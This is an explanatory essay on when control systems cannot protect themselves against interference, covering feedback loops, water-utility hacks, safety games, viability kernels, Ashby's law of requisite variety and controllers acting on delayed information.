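# When a control system cannot protect itself: interference that is too fast or cannot be sensed

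## Control loops, interference and self-protection

A control system keeps some part of the physical world in a wanted condition by measuring it and acting on it. A thermostat does this for the temperature of a room, an autopilot for the heading of an aircraft, and a cabinet of electronics beside a pump for the water pressure in a town. Such a system is often disturbed by changes in the weather, stuck parts and, occasionally, break-ins. Engineers want the system to detect the trouble, choose a response and carry it out by itself before any harm follows. A better design often achieves this, but in some surroundings no design can, and it is possible to say fairly exactly which surroundings those are.

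### The feedback loop

Nearly all of these systems use a feedback loop, which has four parts. The physical process is what the system controls, such as the water in a storage tower. A sensor measures the process. A controller, now usually a small computer, uses the measurement to determine the response. An actuator, such as a pump or a valve, carries out that response.

Suppose a town wants four metres of water in its tower and the sensor reads 3.6. The controller compares the two figures and switches the pump on. It keeps comparing new readings with the target, and at four metres it switches the pump off. American waterworks use small computers called programmable logic controllers for this. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* (2026) explains that they read pressure, water chemistry and tank levels and run the pumps, valves and alarms accordingly. They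 also send their data to a central computer, where staff can watch a dashboard and send commands back, sometimes over the internet.

The alternative to feedback is to act without measuring. A boiler on a timer heats the house for the same two hours whether the windows are open or shut. Feedback does better because the controller doesn't have to identify the cause of a change to correct it. If the water level in the tower drops, the controller makes the same correction whether the cause is a leak, a fire or sprinklers running on a hot afternoon. But the controller responds only to its readings, so it doesn't correct anything that leaves them unchanged.

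Going round the loop also takes time. A digital controller can only sample at intervals, as Cardenas (2019) notes in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, a chapter of a British reference work on computer security. Then the computer has to compute, the command has to travel, the valve has to turn and the water has to move. A late correction can make things worse. A radiator keeps giving off heat after the boiler stops, so a good thermostat switches the boiler off a little before the room reaches the set temperature. With a crude thermostat, the room overshoots that temperature and swings between too hot and too cold.

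### Disturbance, fault and attack

In control engineering, a disturbance is something outside that pushes on the process while the equipment stays sound, such as a gust of wind on an aircraft or a hill under a car on cruise control. A fault occurs when part of the equipment stops doing its job, for example because a level sensor sticks or a technician enters a wrong setting. An attack is trouble that somebody causes on purpose.

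In practice the words overlap. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) tried to give reliability and security engineers a common vocabulary, in which "fault" covers nearly everything. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the system's service departs from what it should be. Many errors never lead to a failure. They classify faults from eight viewpoints, including whether the cause lies inside or outside the system, whether nature or people produced it, and whether anyone meant harm. Of 256 possible combinations, they find 31 likely. A cosmic ray upsetting a chip falls under one of these, and someone warming a memory chip with a hairdryer to cause errors that let them past the security software falls under another.

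The cosmic ray and the hairdryer are more alike than their labels suggest. An external fault usually does damage only where the system already has a weakness, and Avižienis and colleagues note that an intrusion closely resembles a physical fault that gets in through missing shielding. The feedback loop responds to effects, and a litre of water raises the level in a tank by the same amount whether it comes from a burst pipe or a saboteur's hose.

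*Interference* is any outside influence that changes the state or working of a system against its purpose, whether by accident or by intent. It includes disturbances, attacks, and faults with external causes. A programming mistake already in the controller when it left the factory is a weakness through which interference can enter, but is not itself interference.

Treating accidents and attacks alike is risky in one respect. Cardenas argues that safety equipment generally relies on the assumption that failures are independent and unintended. For example, operators run power grids so that losing any one component, such as a generator or a line, leaves the rest working. This works only if the protective equipment reacts as its engineers configured it, and an attacker can change the configuration first. Any claim that a system withstands interference must therefore specify what the interference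 can do, because a well-informed attacker can do things that no storm would.

### Two meanings of "embedded"

An embedded computer sits inside a machine and does a few fixed jobs for it. These jobs need little computing power, so the computer is built with little. Cardenas notes that some of these devices run without an operating system. Industrial control equipment also usually stays in service for at least 25 years, and some of it was designed when engineers could trust everything on the same network.

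The other meaning comes from the theory of rational agents. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) introduces it with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the buttons, and nothing in the game can affect him. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to affect and is made of the same stuff, so her own parts can change or break like anything else in it.

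A real controller is in Emmy's position, although textbook diagrams put it in Alexei's, in a box of its own with one arrow going in and one coming out. If the controller hangs on the wall of a pump house, the flood it should prevent can short out its power supply, and an intruder who reaches the valve can probably reach the computer too. Cardenas lists eight points at which an attacker can strike a control system, and only one of them is the physical process. The others are the sensors, the controller, the actuators, the supervisory computer through which staff change the settings, and the three links between these parts. A controller that is embedded in both senses has limited resources, and the parts it uses to protect the system need protection themselves.

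### Self-protection as a design goal

In March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, proposed autonomic computing, named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious control. IBM was then more worried about complexity than sabotage, because software had grown to tens of millions of lines of code and skilled administrators could barely keep up with it.

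*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) sets out four things that a self-managing system would do. In self-configuration, components set themselves up according to policies that people state in general terms. In self-optimisation, the system continually tunes its own performance. In self-healing, it detects, diagnoses and repairs local faults. In self-protection, it defends against problems that self-healing does not fix, namely large attacks and failures that spread between components until the whole system is at risk. Self-protection also includes using early reports from sensors to prevent problems.

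Other writers define self-protection slightly differently. In *Biologically-Inspired Concepts for Self-Management of Complexity*, Sterritt and Hinchey say a self-protecting system should defend itself against "accidental or malicious external attack", a category almost as broad as interference. They add that the system must be aware of threats and able to handle them. *Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation* (Kennedy, 2008) uses the term to mean recovery from faults and intrusions without outside help. Kennedy had earlier worked with Aaron Sloman on a software agent that repairs its own damaged parts.

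The mechanism is the same in all of these. Kephart and Chess attach a manager program to whatever needs managing, such as a database or a printer, and the manager repeats four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. This is the feedback loop from the water example, applied to a database. Monitoring corresponds to the sensor, analysis and planning to the controller, and execution to the actuator. Ali and Fransen (2025) still build on this scheme in *Set of ACR development guidelines*, written for the Dutch research organisation TNO.

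Self-protection that relies on a control loop has the loop's limits as well as its strengths. Sterritt and Hinchey partly address these limits with a "reflex", a signal that conveys only urgency, so that other parts of the system can act at once while slower, more careful loops work out a diagnosis. Kephart and Chess set no limit on how fast or how well hidden attacks may be, but they were proposing a research agenda and did not guarantee protection against all such attacks.

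The case for self-protection is clearest where no person can respond in time. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, argues for software that runs on a vehicle or machine and defends it unaided. If a criminal takes over a fast-moving car or an aircraft in flight, the response has to come within seconds or less, which is too fast for a team of specialists in a distant control room. Competent malware may also cut or fake the link to that room. Where even planning would take too long, Kott's software would fall back on simple rules that tie a condition directly to an action. Ali and Fransen see the same mismatch in ordinary computer networks, where the response still runs mostly at human speed, far slower than automated attacks.

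Distance can have the same effect without an enemy. On 18 November 2026 the space probe Voyager 1 reached one light-day from Earth. A message sent at eight on Monday morning gets a reply at about eight on Wednesday morning, as the project's manager, Suzanne Dodd, explained in Strickland's *Voyager 1 will reach one light-day from Earth in 2026* (2025). Four days before the milestone, engineers noticed that the probe's radio signal was arriving without data. Finding the cause could take weeks or longer, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* (2026). The signal's arrival showed that another computer on board was still keeping the antenna pointed at Earth. The probe has to do this without waiting two days for instructions, because it receives them through that antenna.

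People are not always too slow to respond, though. In July 2026 hackers struck water systems in at least seven U.S. states. In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700, an operator found the treatment plant's pump stopped. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that workers took manual control and had the water flowing again in a couple of hours. Meanwhile, the town drew on a reserve in a local tank, which mattered as much as the workers did because it gave them the time they needed.

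Texas had seen a similar wave in January 2024. In Abernathy, city staff caught the intruders within 30 seconds and cut them off as they were trying to change passwords, according to *Tiny Texas City Repels Russia-Tied Hackers Eyeing Water System* (Insurance Journal, 2024). In Muleshoe, another small town in the region, a resident phoned the city to report an overflowing water tank, and staff then found that they had largely lost control of the system. The tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes before staff took the hacked machine offline and switched to manual operation, according to the city manager in *Russia-linked hacking group suspected of carrying out cyberattack on Texas water facility* (Lyngaas, 2024).

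A group called Cyber Army of Russia Reborn posted a video that appears to show the Muleshoe break-in. An indictment the US Justice Department announced in December 2025 alleges that the group's attacks on water systems in several states damaged controls and spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water. The defendant pleaded not guilty.

### The tank

A simplified version of Muleshoe makes a good test case. A 100-litre tank contains 50 litres of water. A sensor reports the water level to a controller, which can open a drain. The drain is closed when the system is idle and removes 5 litres a second when fully open. An intruder can add water. The only harm is overflow, and the system has failed to protect itself if the tank overflows even once.

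The set-up deliberately leaves open how fast the intruder can pour, how long the controller takes to react, and whether the intruder can tamper with the sensor as well as the water. Whether the tank is invulnerable, meaning that it has a strategy that keeps the water below the rim whatever the intruder does, depends on these details. For the tank, as for a car or a space probe, the first questions are whether the system can respond in time and whether it can detect that anything is happening.

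## What it means to be invulnerable in an environment

Whether the tank can protect itself depends on four things. The first is the *safe set*, the states that count as unharmed, which for the tank means any level from empty up to 100 litres. The second is the starting state, here 50 litres with the drain closed. The third is the interference that the environment allows, such as any pattern of pouring that never exceeds 4 litres a second. The fourth is the information the controller has when it acts, which could be the current level, a reading from two seconds ago, or no reading.

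A system is *invulnerable* in an environment if it has a strategy that keeps the state in the safe set against every interference the environment allows. A strategy is a rule that gives an action for every series of readings the controller might receive. *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines a controller's winning strategy as one that wins every course of events that can occur while the controller follows it.

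To be invulnerable in an environment, a controller needs a single strategy that copes with all the interference it could face there. A separate answer to each attack isn't enough, because the controller doesn't know in advance which attack is coming. In rock paper scissors, for example, a player can't tell which move will win until the opponent has played.

The tank is invulnerable if the intruder can pour in at most 4 litres a second and the controller reads the level without delay, because opening the drain fully whenever the level rises prevents a flood. Bad software can still let the tank flood, but a working strategy exists and better software can follow it. If the intruder can pour in 6 litres a second, the tank is vulnerable, because it can gain at least a litre a second whatever the controller does and be full within 50 seconds. No change to the software would prevent this, although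 a bigger drain would.

### Robustness, fault tolerance and resilience

A related engineering term is *robust*. A robust controller keeps working acceptably when the equipment or surroundings differ somewhat from the designer's model, for example when silt has narrowed the drain so that it removes only 4.6 litres a second. Robustness usually comes in degrees, but a claim of robustness becomes a claim of invulnerability if the designer lists exactly which deviations count and requires that the level never pass the rim under any of them.

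*Fault tolerance* means that a system keeps working when one of its parts breaks. Kennedy describes the classic arrangement, in which a backup takes over if the primary component fails. A tank with a spare drain can still empty when the main drain jams, but the spare doesn't help if an intruder pours in liquid faster than the working drain can remove it.

*Resilience* usually refers to recovery after harm. Muleshoe's water system was fairly resilient, because staff regained control within the hour. But it had already failed the standard set for the tank, because water had gone over the rim. A town that cares only about having enough water tomorrow could include a brief overflow in the safe set, and the same events would then count as a success.

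### Which states the controller can defend

A system can be inside its safe set with no way of staying there. A procedure for finding the states that a controller can defend starts with the whole safe set and removes every state from which some interference can force the system out at the next step, whatever the controller does. Interference may still be able to force the system from some of the remaining states into the removed ones, so the procedure repeats the test on the smaller set. When a round removes nothing, the controller can defend every state that is left.

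Suppose the intruder arrives with a tanker lorry holding 140 litres and can pour up to 7 litres a second. The drain removes 5 litres a second, so the level rises by at most 2 litres a second until the lorry is empty. The state now has to include the water left in the lorry as well as the level in the tank. The first round strikes out levels above 98 litres if the lorry holds at least 7 litres, enough for one second at full flow. The second strikes out levels above 96 if it holds at least 14. The process stops after twenty rounds, because a full lorry is empty after twenty seconds at full flow, and the limit for a full lorry is then 60 litres. The tank starts at 50, so the controller can defend it. If the lorry held 210 litres, the limit would be 40 and the controller could not guarantee the tank's safety from the start. With an unlimited supply, the rounds would continue until every level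 was struck out.

Geeraerts, Goossens and Stainer (2014), in *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games*, illustrate the method with a game. Two players take turns putting one or two balls into an urn. There are eight balls, and whoever puts in the last one loses. A player who finds seven balls must put in the eighth and loses. So a player who finds five or six can win by leaving seven, and a player who finds four can be forced to lose, because they can only leave five or six. By the same reasoning, a player who finds one ball can be forced to lose. The first player can therefore always win by leaving one ball, then four, then seven.

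A position on the opponent's turn is struck out if any move leads to a lost state, because the opponent may make that move, while a position on the controller's turn is struck out only if every available move leads to a lost state. Geeraerts and colleagues note that the winning player in any such game needs no memory of earlier moves, so if the controller has a winning strategy, it has one that depends only on the current state.

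*Games on Graphs* (2024) proves that in a finite game where the players take turns and see everything, one side or the other has a winning strategy from each starting position. The method therefore always gives a verdict for such games. If it strikes out a state because the controller cannot defend it, the opponent has a strategy that forces the harm from there.

According to *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022), the running time of the calculation grows only in proportion to the number of possible moves in the game, but the games tend to be enormous. In the applications that Geeraerts and colleagues consider, such as scheduling tasks on several processors, the number of states grows at least exponentially with the size of the original problem.

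When states vary continuously, as levels, speeds and temperatures do, the set that survives the striking out is called the *discriminating kernel*. Without interference, it reduces to the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which the controller can keep the system safe. One way to compute the discriminating kernel is *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, which *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) presents as a game between the controller and the disturbance. The controller acts to maximise, and the disturbance to minimise, a number that is roughly the smallest headroom that will ever remain, where headroom is how far the state can drift before it leaves the safe set. A differential equation gives the number's value for each starting state when both act optimally, and the kernel consists of the states where the value is zero or more.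 With the 140-litre lorry, the value is 10 litres if the tank starts at 50, zero if it starts at 60, and minus 10 if it starts at 70.

The viability kernel can be much smaller than the safe set. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, computed it for miniature race cars about 10 centimetres long on a track 37 centimetres wide. They described each state by the car's position, its heading and one of a fixed set of speeds and turning rates. The kernel contained only about 35 per cent of the states in which the car was on the track. The excluded states include those in which the car is well within the track's edges but already moving too fast for the next bend.

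The method requires a lot of computation because it lays a grid over the states, and the size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of quantities it covers. Their finer grid, which covered four quantities, had about 157 million points. Computing the viability kernel took about twelve hours. They then treated the rounding error between grid points as an opponent and computed a discriminating kernel, which took more than four and a half days.

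In simulations of 10,000 time steps, the car left the track in 10 steps with a planner that ignored the kernels and in 0 to 6 with planners that used them. Laps were also slightly faster with the kernels. A proof that a controller can defend a state applies only to the model used in the calculation. Here, that model was a simplified car that changes speed instantly, whereas the simulated car followed a fuller model.

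### Who moves first

Suppose an intruder picks *a* or *b*, and the system survives only if the controller picks the same letter. If the controller sees the intruder's letter first, it can copy that letter, and the system always survives. If the controller has to pick first, it can't guarantee survival, because the intruder can pick the other letter. The two versions have the same safe set, starting state and available moves, and differ only in what the controller knows when it picks.

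The intruder may have no sure win either. If both sides write down their letters in secret, neither can be certain of the result. The theorem that one side can force a win from every position doesn't apply, because it assumes that the players see each other's moves. Fränzle and colleagues give a similar example with coins. The controller lays a coin, the environment lays one, and the controller lays another. The environment wins if its coin matches the controller's second. A controller that sees the environment's coin in time lays the opposite face and wins. A controller that gets its information late has to choose both its coins before seeing the environment's, so neither side can be sure of winning.

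The same issue arises in calculating kernels. For the discriminating kernel, the controller knows the current disturbance when it responds, so a state is kept if every disturbance has some response that works. Liniger and Lygeros also mention the *leadership kernel*, for which the controller lacks this knowledge. The test is then harder, because a single response must work against every disturbance. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) points out that whoever chooses second may gain from knowing the other's choice. A cautious calculation in discrete steps should therefore let the disturbance choose second.

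If overflow is the only harm, it makes no difference whether the tank's controller acts before or after the intruder, because a fully open drain is the right response to any inflow. The order matters if the level also has to stay up. Suppose the safe set runs from 48 to 52 litres, the tank starts at 50, and each second the intruder adds either 5 litres or nothing. A controller that detects the inflow before acting can drain exactly that amount. If the controller has to act first, no amount is sure to be safe, because draining more than 2 litres takes the level too low if the intruder adds nothing, and draining less than 3 leaves it too high if the intruder adds 5.

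### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The tank's drain fails because it is too weak, but a controller can also fail because it has too few different responses. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), worked out a limit of this kind in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

Ashby's model is a table. A disturbance determines the row, the regulator detects which row it is and selects a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. In one example with five rows and four columns, the regulator can always get outcome *a*. It can't always get *b*, because some rows don't contain it, and it can never get *c*, because *c* isn't in the table.

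Little can be said in general about an arbitrary table, so Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column. A regulator that always gave the same response would then get a different outcome for every disturbance, so to keep the outcome steady it has to change its response for each one.

In a table with nine disturbances as rows and three responses as columns, any particular outcome can appear at most once in each column, so it can be the result for at most three of the nine disturbances. The regulator therefore can't reduce the number of different outcomes below three. If only two outcomes lie in the safe set, the system is not invulnerable, however well it chooses its responses. In general, with *r* disturbances and *c* responses, the minimum number of different outcomes is *r* divided by *c*.

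Even three outcomes may not be achievable. In Ashby's example of a nine-by-three table, the best possible play leaves five outcomes, because the table has five rows, no two of which share an entry.

Ashby summarizes the *law of requisite variety* as "variety can destroy variety". Variety is the number of distinct possibilities. When it is measured on a logarithmic scale, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses.

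The slogan leaves out the assumption about the columns, which is false for many real systems. If overflow is the only harm, the tank needs just one response, an open drain, for every inflow of up to 5 litres a second. All those inflows lead to the same acceptable outcome, "no overflow", which therefore appears many times in one column. Ashby covers such cases with a weaker version of the law. If each outcome appears *k* times in a column, the minimum drops to *r*/(*kc*), so when *k* is three, all nine disturbances might lead to a single outcome. A tortoise's shell, another of Ashby's examples, works this way. Many kinds of bites and blows have much the same harmless result, and the tortoise doesn't have to tell them apart.

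Where the assumption does hold, the regulator needs information as well as responses. If it has nine responses but its sensor has only three possible readings, a fixed strategy can use at most three of the nine, so the minimum is again three outcomes. In Ashby's words, the capacity of a regulator R "cannot exceed R's capacity as a channel of communication". If interference leaves the readings exactly as they would have been without it, the channel carries no information about that interference.

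In one of the book's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, or ten million in all. Ten signallers send the general reports for eight hours a day, each at 60 letters a minute and 2 bits a letter. Their reports total 576,000 bits a day, under 6 per cent of what the general would need to counter every manoeuvre. The general's orders, at 360,000 bits a day, also fall short. A general can win without countering every manoeuvre, since many make no difference to the result. The law limits complete regulation, in which the regulator cancels every difference between one disturbance and another.

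### Why nothing is invulnerable in every environment

People sometimes hope for a system that could protect itself anywhere. The argument against this is short:

1. The system can come to harm. At least one state that it could get into lies outside the safe set.
2. For every strategy the controller could follow, some possible interference defeats it.
3. "Every environment" includes one that allows all of those interferences.
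4. A system is invulnerable in an environment only if it has a strategy that survives everything the environment allows.

Every such system is therefore vulnerable in at least one environment. The tank is vulnerable in one where somebody can tip in 200 litres within a second.

The fourth premise is the definition. The first excludes trivial cases, such as a tank whose owner doesn't mind floods. The argument depends mostly on the second. The obvious reason to accept it is that any actuator has a maximum strength and a stronger push can overwhelm it. The letter game gives another reason, because a controller that has to commit first loses to one of the intruder's two choices even though the intruder is no stronger.

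Each system has some environment that defeats it, but the same environment need not defeat them all. For example, a 300-litre tank that starts at 50 litres can take the added 200 litres without opening its drain. A system may also never meet the environment that would defeat it.

The third premise should cover only environments that could exist, because an environment that breaks the laws of physics is no reason to call a tank vulnerable. The argument still holds with this restriction, since it doesn't depend on an infinitely fast flood. Physical limits would protect the tank only if they were lower than what the tank can handle, and an ordinary fire hose delivers more than 5 litres a second. Physical limits don't help in the letter game either, where both sides have the same two moves. Ashby makes a similar point about requisite variety, which does not depend on the properties of matter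 and which no new device can overturn. He treats it as similar to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot.

The objection holds for particular places. If the only pipe into the room can carry no more than 4 litres a second, an engineer can reasonably leave larger flows out of the description of the environment, and the tank is invulnerable in the environment as described. This holds only as long as nobody brings in another source of water, such as a hose.

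A high probability of survival, rather than certainty, is often enough for accidents. Rain falls without regard to the size of the drain, so past rainfall is a reasonable guide to how often the tank will overflow. A high probability may offer little assurance against an intruder, who can choose how to attack. If the tank survives 999 out of 1,000 kinds of attack, an intruder who discovers the remaining kind can use it every time.

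Some probabilities do hold against an opponent who chooses. In the letter game, a controller that has to commit first can toss a coin to pick its letter. It will then match the intruder half the time whatever the intruder does, provided the intruder doesn't see the result before choosing. Fränzle and colleagues show that in some games where delay leaves neither side with a sure win, a controller that chooses at random can win with probability one. They also prove that for any fraction between zero and one, there is a game in which the controller's best play wins with exactly that probability.

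The claim "survives with probability at least 0.99 against anything the environment allows" is precise and, for many purposes, useful, but it is weaker than invulnerability. It also needs a stated number of attacks, because a system with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each attack has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred, if the chances are independent. No high probability of survival can hold in every environment, because adding 200 litres in one second will flood the tank however the controller chooses its actions.

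## Interference that acts faster than the system can respond

A controller can choose the right response and still fail because the response takes effect too late. If the inflow is 4 litres a second, the tank's controller only has to open the drain, but it must do so before the tank is full. The *reaction time* is the time from the start of the interference until the response takes effect. The *deadline* is the latest moment at which the response can take effect and still prevent the harm. A system that waits for interference before responding is safe only if its response takes effect by the deadline.

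### Where the time goes

Reaction time covers detection, decision and action, so it includes every delay in the feedback loop. Filtering noise out of a sensor's readings adds to it. Some delays are deliberate. Larsen and Zimmermann (2025) point out in *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* that chemical plants often run safety checks before allowing a change.

In *Virtual stick balancing*, Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019) measured several of these parts separately. They had 27 people balance a simulated stick on a computer screen by moving a mouse. In a preliminary test, participants took an average of 227 milliseconds to press a button when a light flashed. Choosing between two buttons took 258 milliseconds, about 30 more. To measure the delay during balancing itself, the experimenters made the stick vanish for half a second and timed the first large correction after it came back. The average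 was 270 milliseconds. The equipment added another 122 milliseconds: 64 for the screen to show a mouse movement, about 50 for filtering and about 8 for the wait between screen refreshes. The equipment therefore accounted for nearly a third of the whole loop's delay of roughly 390 milliseconds.

Speeding up one part of a control system helps little if most of the delay is in another. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, suggest a demonstration. If you hold your head still and shake your hand in front of your eyes, the hand blurs, but if you hold your hand still and shake your head equally fast, the hand looks much sharper. The brain has to track the moving hand by sight, which is slow, whereas a fast reflex driven by the balance organs steadies the eyes when the head moves. The same muscles move the eyes in both cases, so stronger eye muscles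 would not cure the blur.

### The tank with a slow controller

We assume for now that the controller always notices any inflow, and we include the time this takes in its reaction time. The tank contains 50 litres and has room for 50 more.

At 4 litres a second, the headroom lasts 12.5 seconds, so the controller must open the drain within that time. If it takes 10 seconds, the level peaks at 90 litres and then falls by a litre a second, because the drain removes 5 litres for every 4 that come in. A controller with the same drain and strategy that takes 13 seconds lets water over the rim.

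At 10 litres a second from an unlimited supply, as at 6, the drain is too weak to prevent a flood, however quickly it opens. The tank fills in 10 seconds if the drain opens at once, and in 5 if it never opens. Each second sooner that the drain opens delays the flood by one second, which may give somebody time to reach the intruder's hose.

The controller's speed matters again if the flow stops by itself. Suppose water flows in at 10 litres a second for *D* seconds, and the drain opens after *T* seconds. The level peaks at 50 + 10*D* − 5(*D* − *T*) litres, which stays within 100 if *D* + *T* is at most 10. The tank can therefore take a seven-second burst if the controller reacts within three seconds. If the tanker lorry pours in its 140 litres at 7 litres a second, the level would peak at 90 litres with an instant response. Each second of delay adds the 5 litres that the drain would have removed,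 so the controller has two seconds to react.

If somebody tips in 60 litres at once, the level jumps to 110 and the tank overflows before the controller can respond. The controller could prevent this only by acting before the water is added. Two seconds' warning would give the drain time to remove 10 litres and make room, but the controller would then be acting on a forecast. The same problem arises wherever a single step completes the harm, such as when a software agent deletes the only copy of a database.

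Comparing reaction time with the deadline is therefore useful only after an engineer has checked that the response is strong enough to work. The engineer could also avoid the comparison by leaving the drain open all the time, but then there would be no water.

### Acting on old information

The same response works for every inflow the tank can survive, so a controller that acts late can still choose the right response. Often, though, the right response depends on what the opponent has just done, and a late response may be the wrong one by the time it takes effect.

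Mingshuai Chen, Martin Fränzle and others introduced *games under delayed control* to study this problem. The controller and its environment take turns moving, as in the urn game, but the controller sees moves only after a delay. A delay of 2 hides the latest two moves, one from each side, although the controller still remembers its own. At the start, it has to move before seeing any of the environment's moves. Larsen and Zimmermann note that the problem is equivalent if the controller sees every move immediately but its commands take effect late.

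Fränzle and colleagues give an example of a game that the controller can win at delay 2. A simplified version has three positions, here called Start, Left and Right, and the controller plays *a* or *b*. At Start, both letters are safe, and *a* leads to Left while *b* leads to Right. At Left, *b* loses the game, and after *a* the environment chooses whether the play goes to Right or back to Start. At Right, *a* loses the game, and after *b* the environment chooses between Left and Start.

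With fresh information the game is trivial. At delay 2, the controller knows only where the play stood one round ago, and this turns out to be enough:

- If the play was at Left, it is now at Right or Start, and *b* is safe at both.
- If the play was at Right, it is now at Left or Start, and *a* is safe at both.
- If the play was at Start, the controller's own last letter determined where it went. After *a* it is at Left and after *b* it is at Right, so the controller can safely repeat the letter.

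When the last known position is Start, the controller works out its current position from an old observation and its memory of the actions it has taken since.

The trick fails if the information is two rounds old. Suppose the play was at Left two rounds ago. The controller played *a*, and the environment moved the play to Right or Start. The controller then had to play *b*, in case the play was at Right. If it was at Right, it may now be at Left, where only *a* is safe. If it was at Start, it is now at Right, where only *b* is safe. The controller cannot tell these cases apart, so neither action is guaranteed to be safe.

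A controller that can win at one delay can also win at every shorter delay, because it can ignore the newest information it receives. Chen and colleagues' algorithm uses this fact. It solves the game without delay, discards the losing states, and then raises the delay one step at a time, so each harder problem involves fewer states.

In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) applied the method to simulated driving. They made the automatic driver of the simulator CARLA more reckless and added a safety layer that replaces any action that could lead to a crash. In one scenario, two cars approach a crossing without traffic lights, and the safety layer receives data on the other car's movements up to 1.5 seconds late. Without delay, it braked once and held the brake until the danger had passed. With a longer delay, it braked earlier and switched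 on and off several times, because it had to allow for the worst the other car could have done since the last reading, which the other car usually had not done. The safety layer prevented a collision in every scenario they tried.

So a controller that responds late can sometimes stay safe by keeping further from danger, but this requires more headroom and more computation beforehand. In a second scenario, with pedestrians, preparing the safety layer took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps.

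### How much delay a controller can survive

In some games the controller can win only up to a certain delay, while in others it can win at every delay. A controller that can win at every delay must be able to survive arbitrarily long on moves chosen without any observations, so it could just as well follow a fixed list of moves, like the boiler on a timer.

This also suggests why there is a delay beyond which further delay changes nothing. A controller that can't observe the current position can still track the set of positions the game might be in. A game with *n* positions has at most 2ⁿ such sets. If the controller survives for more than 2ⁿ rounds without observing the position, some set must have occurred twice, and the controller can repeat the moves between those two occurrences forever. Fränzle and colleagues prove that for safety games this threshold is at most exponential in the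 size of the game. They also show that it is sometimes that large, since a controller can win some small games at an exponentially long delay but can't win them if the delay grows by one more round.

Engineers therefore can't always find the answer by trying a few delays. Deciding whether the controller wins a given safety game at every delay is *PSPACE-complete*, which means roughly that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. No known method is fast in all cases. Deciding whether the controller wins at one particular delay is at least as hard when the delay is part of the input. The obvious method, which builds the delay into the game itself, may take doubly exponential time, and Fränzle and colleagues leave open whether a better one exists.

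When a controller acts too late to have a sure win, its opponent does not necessarily have one either, as the coin game showed. But the opponent does have one if it can see the moves the controller has already committed to. Fränzle and colleagues prove that a controller whose information is *k* rounds old has a sure win exactly when it could also win while announcing its moves *k* rounds in advance.

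This is the version to plan for in security, because an intruder who has a copy of the controller's program and can see what it has sensed so far can work out the commands that are still waiting to take effect. The controller can keep those commands secret only if it makes some of its choices at random.

### Responding before the event

Delay does less harm when the controller can predict what state the system will be in when its order takes effect. Larsen and Zimmermann illustrate this with a Lego production line. A conveyor belt carries a box past four stations, and the box spends between 8 and 10 seconds at each. The controller must make a piston at the last station kick the box off the belt while the box is there. It can give two different orders, but the kick comes 13 seconds after one and 22 seconds after the other.

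A controller that waited until the box was in front of the piston would always be too late, because the kick comes 22 seconds after it is ordered and the box is gone after 10. The solution is to order the kick as soon as the box reaches the second station. The box then reaches the piston 16 to 20 seconds later and leaves it after 24 seconds at the earliest, so it is certain to be there when the kick comes at 22 seconds.

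If the box instead spends between 6 and 10 seconds at each station, the 22-second kick is no longer safe, because the box could leave the piston after 18 seconds or still be on its way there after 19. Once the box reaches the third station, it is certain to be at the piston only between 10 and 12 seconds later, and the controller's fastest kick takes 13. Larsen and Zimmermann report that no strategy works. The delays are the same as before, but the controller fails because the belt is less predictable. An adversary can likewise beat a slow system by acting irregularly, without acting any faster.

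They also prove that if any number of orders may be waiting at once, no algorithm can decide for every such system whether a working strategy exists. This holds even when the controller has no opponent. If the number of waiting orders has a fixed limit, an algorithm exists, but its running time is doubly exponential.

### Processes that run away by themselves

The tank's level stays where it is if nobody touches it, but a stick balanced on a fingertip falls faster the further it leans. Engineers call a process like this *unstable*. A controller can stabilize such a process only if its delay is below some limit, no matter how much force it can apply.

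Let *x* be the stick's small deviation from upright and *u* the controller's correction. Then

x″ = w²x − u,

where x″ is the acceleration of the deviation and *w* measures how quickly the stick falls. If nobody corrects it, the deviation soon grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 1/*w* seconds. For a uniform stick of length *L* on a hinged base, w² = 3g/(2L), with *g* the acceleration due to gravity, so short sticks fall faster. For a one-metre stick, 1/*w* is about a quarter of a second.

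A simple controller corrects in proportion to the deviation and to its speed. This is *proportional-derivative* feedback, and if the information is τ seconds old it has the form

u(t) = p·x(t − τ) + d·x′(t − τ).

The designer chooses the strengths *p* and *d*. If *p* is less than w², the correction is weaker than the pull of gravity and the stick falls. If *p* is too large, the late corrections overshoot and the stick swings back and forth more and more widely.

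To find where the swinging begins, look for a swing that neither grows nor dies away. Putting a steady swing of frequency ω into the two equations gives

p = (w² + ω²)·cos(ωτ).

For slow swings, this is approximately w² + ω²(1 − w²τ²/2). If the bracket is positive, the value is above w², which leaves a range of *p* strong enough to hold the stick and weak enough not to overshoot. Otherwise no value of *p* works, so the delay τ must be below √2/*w*.

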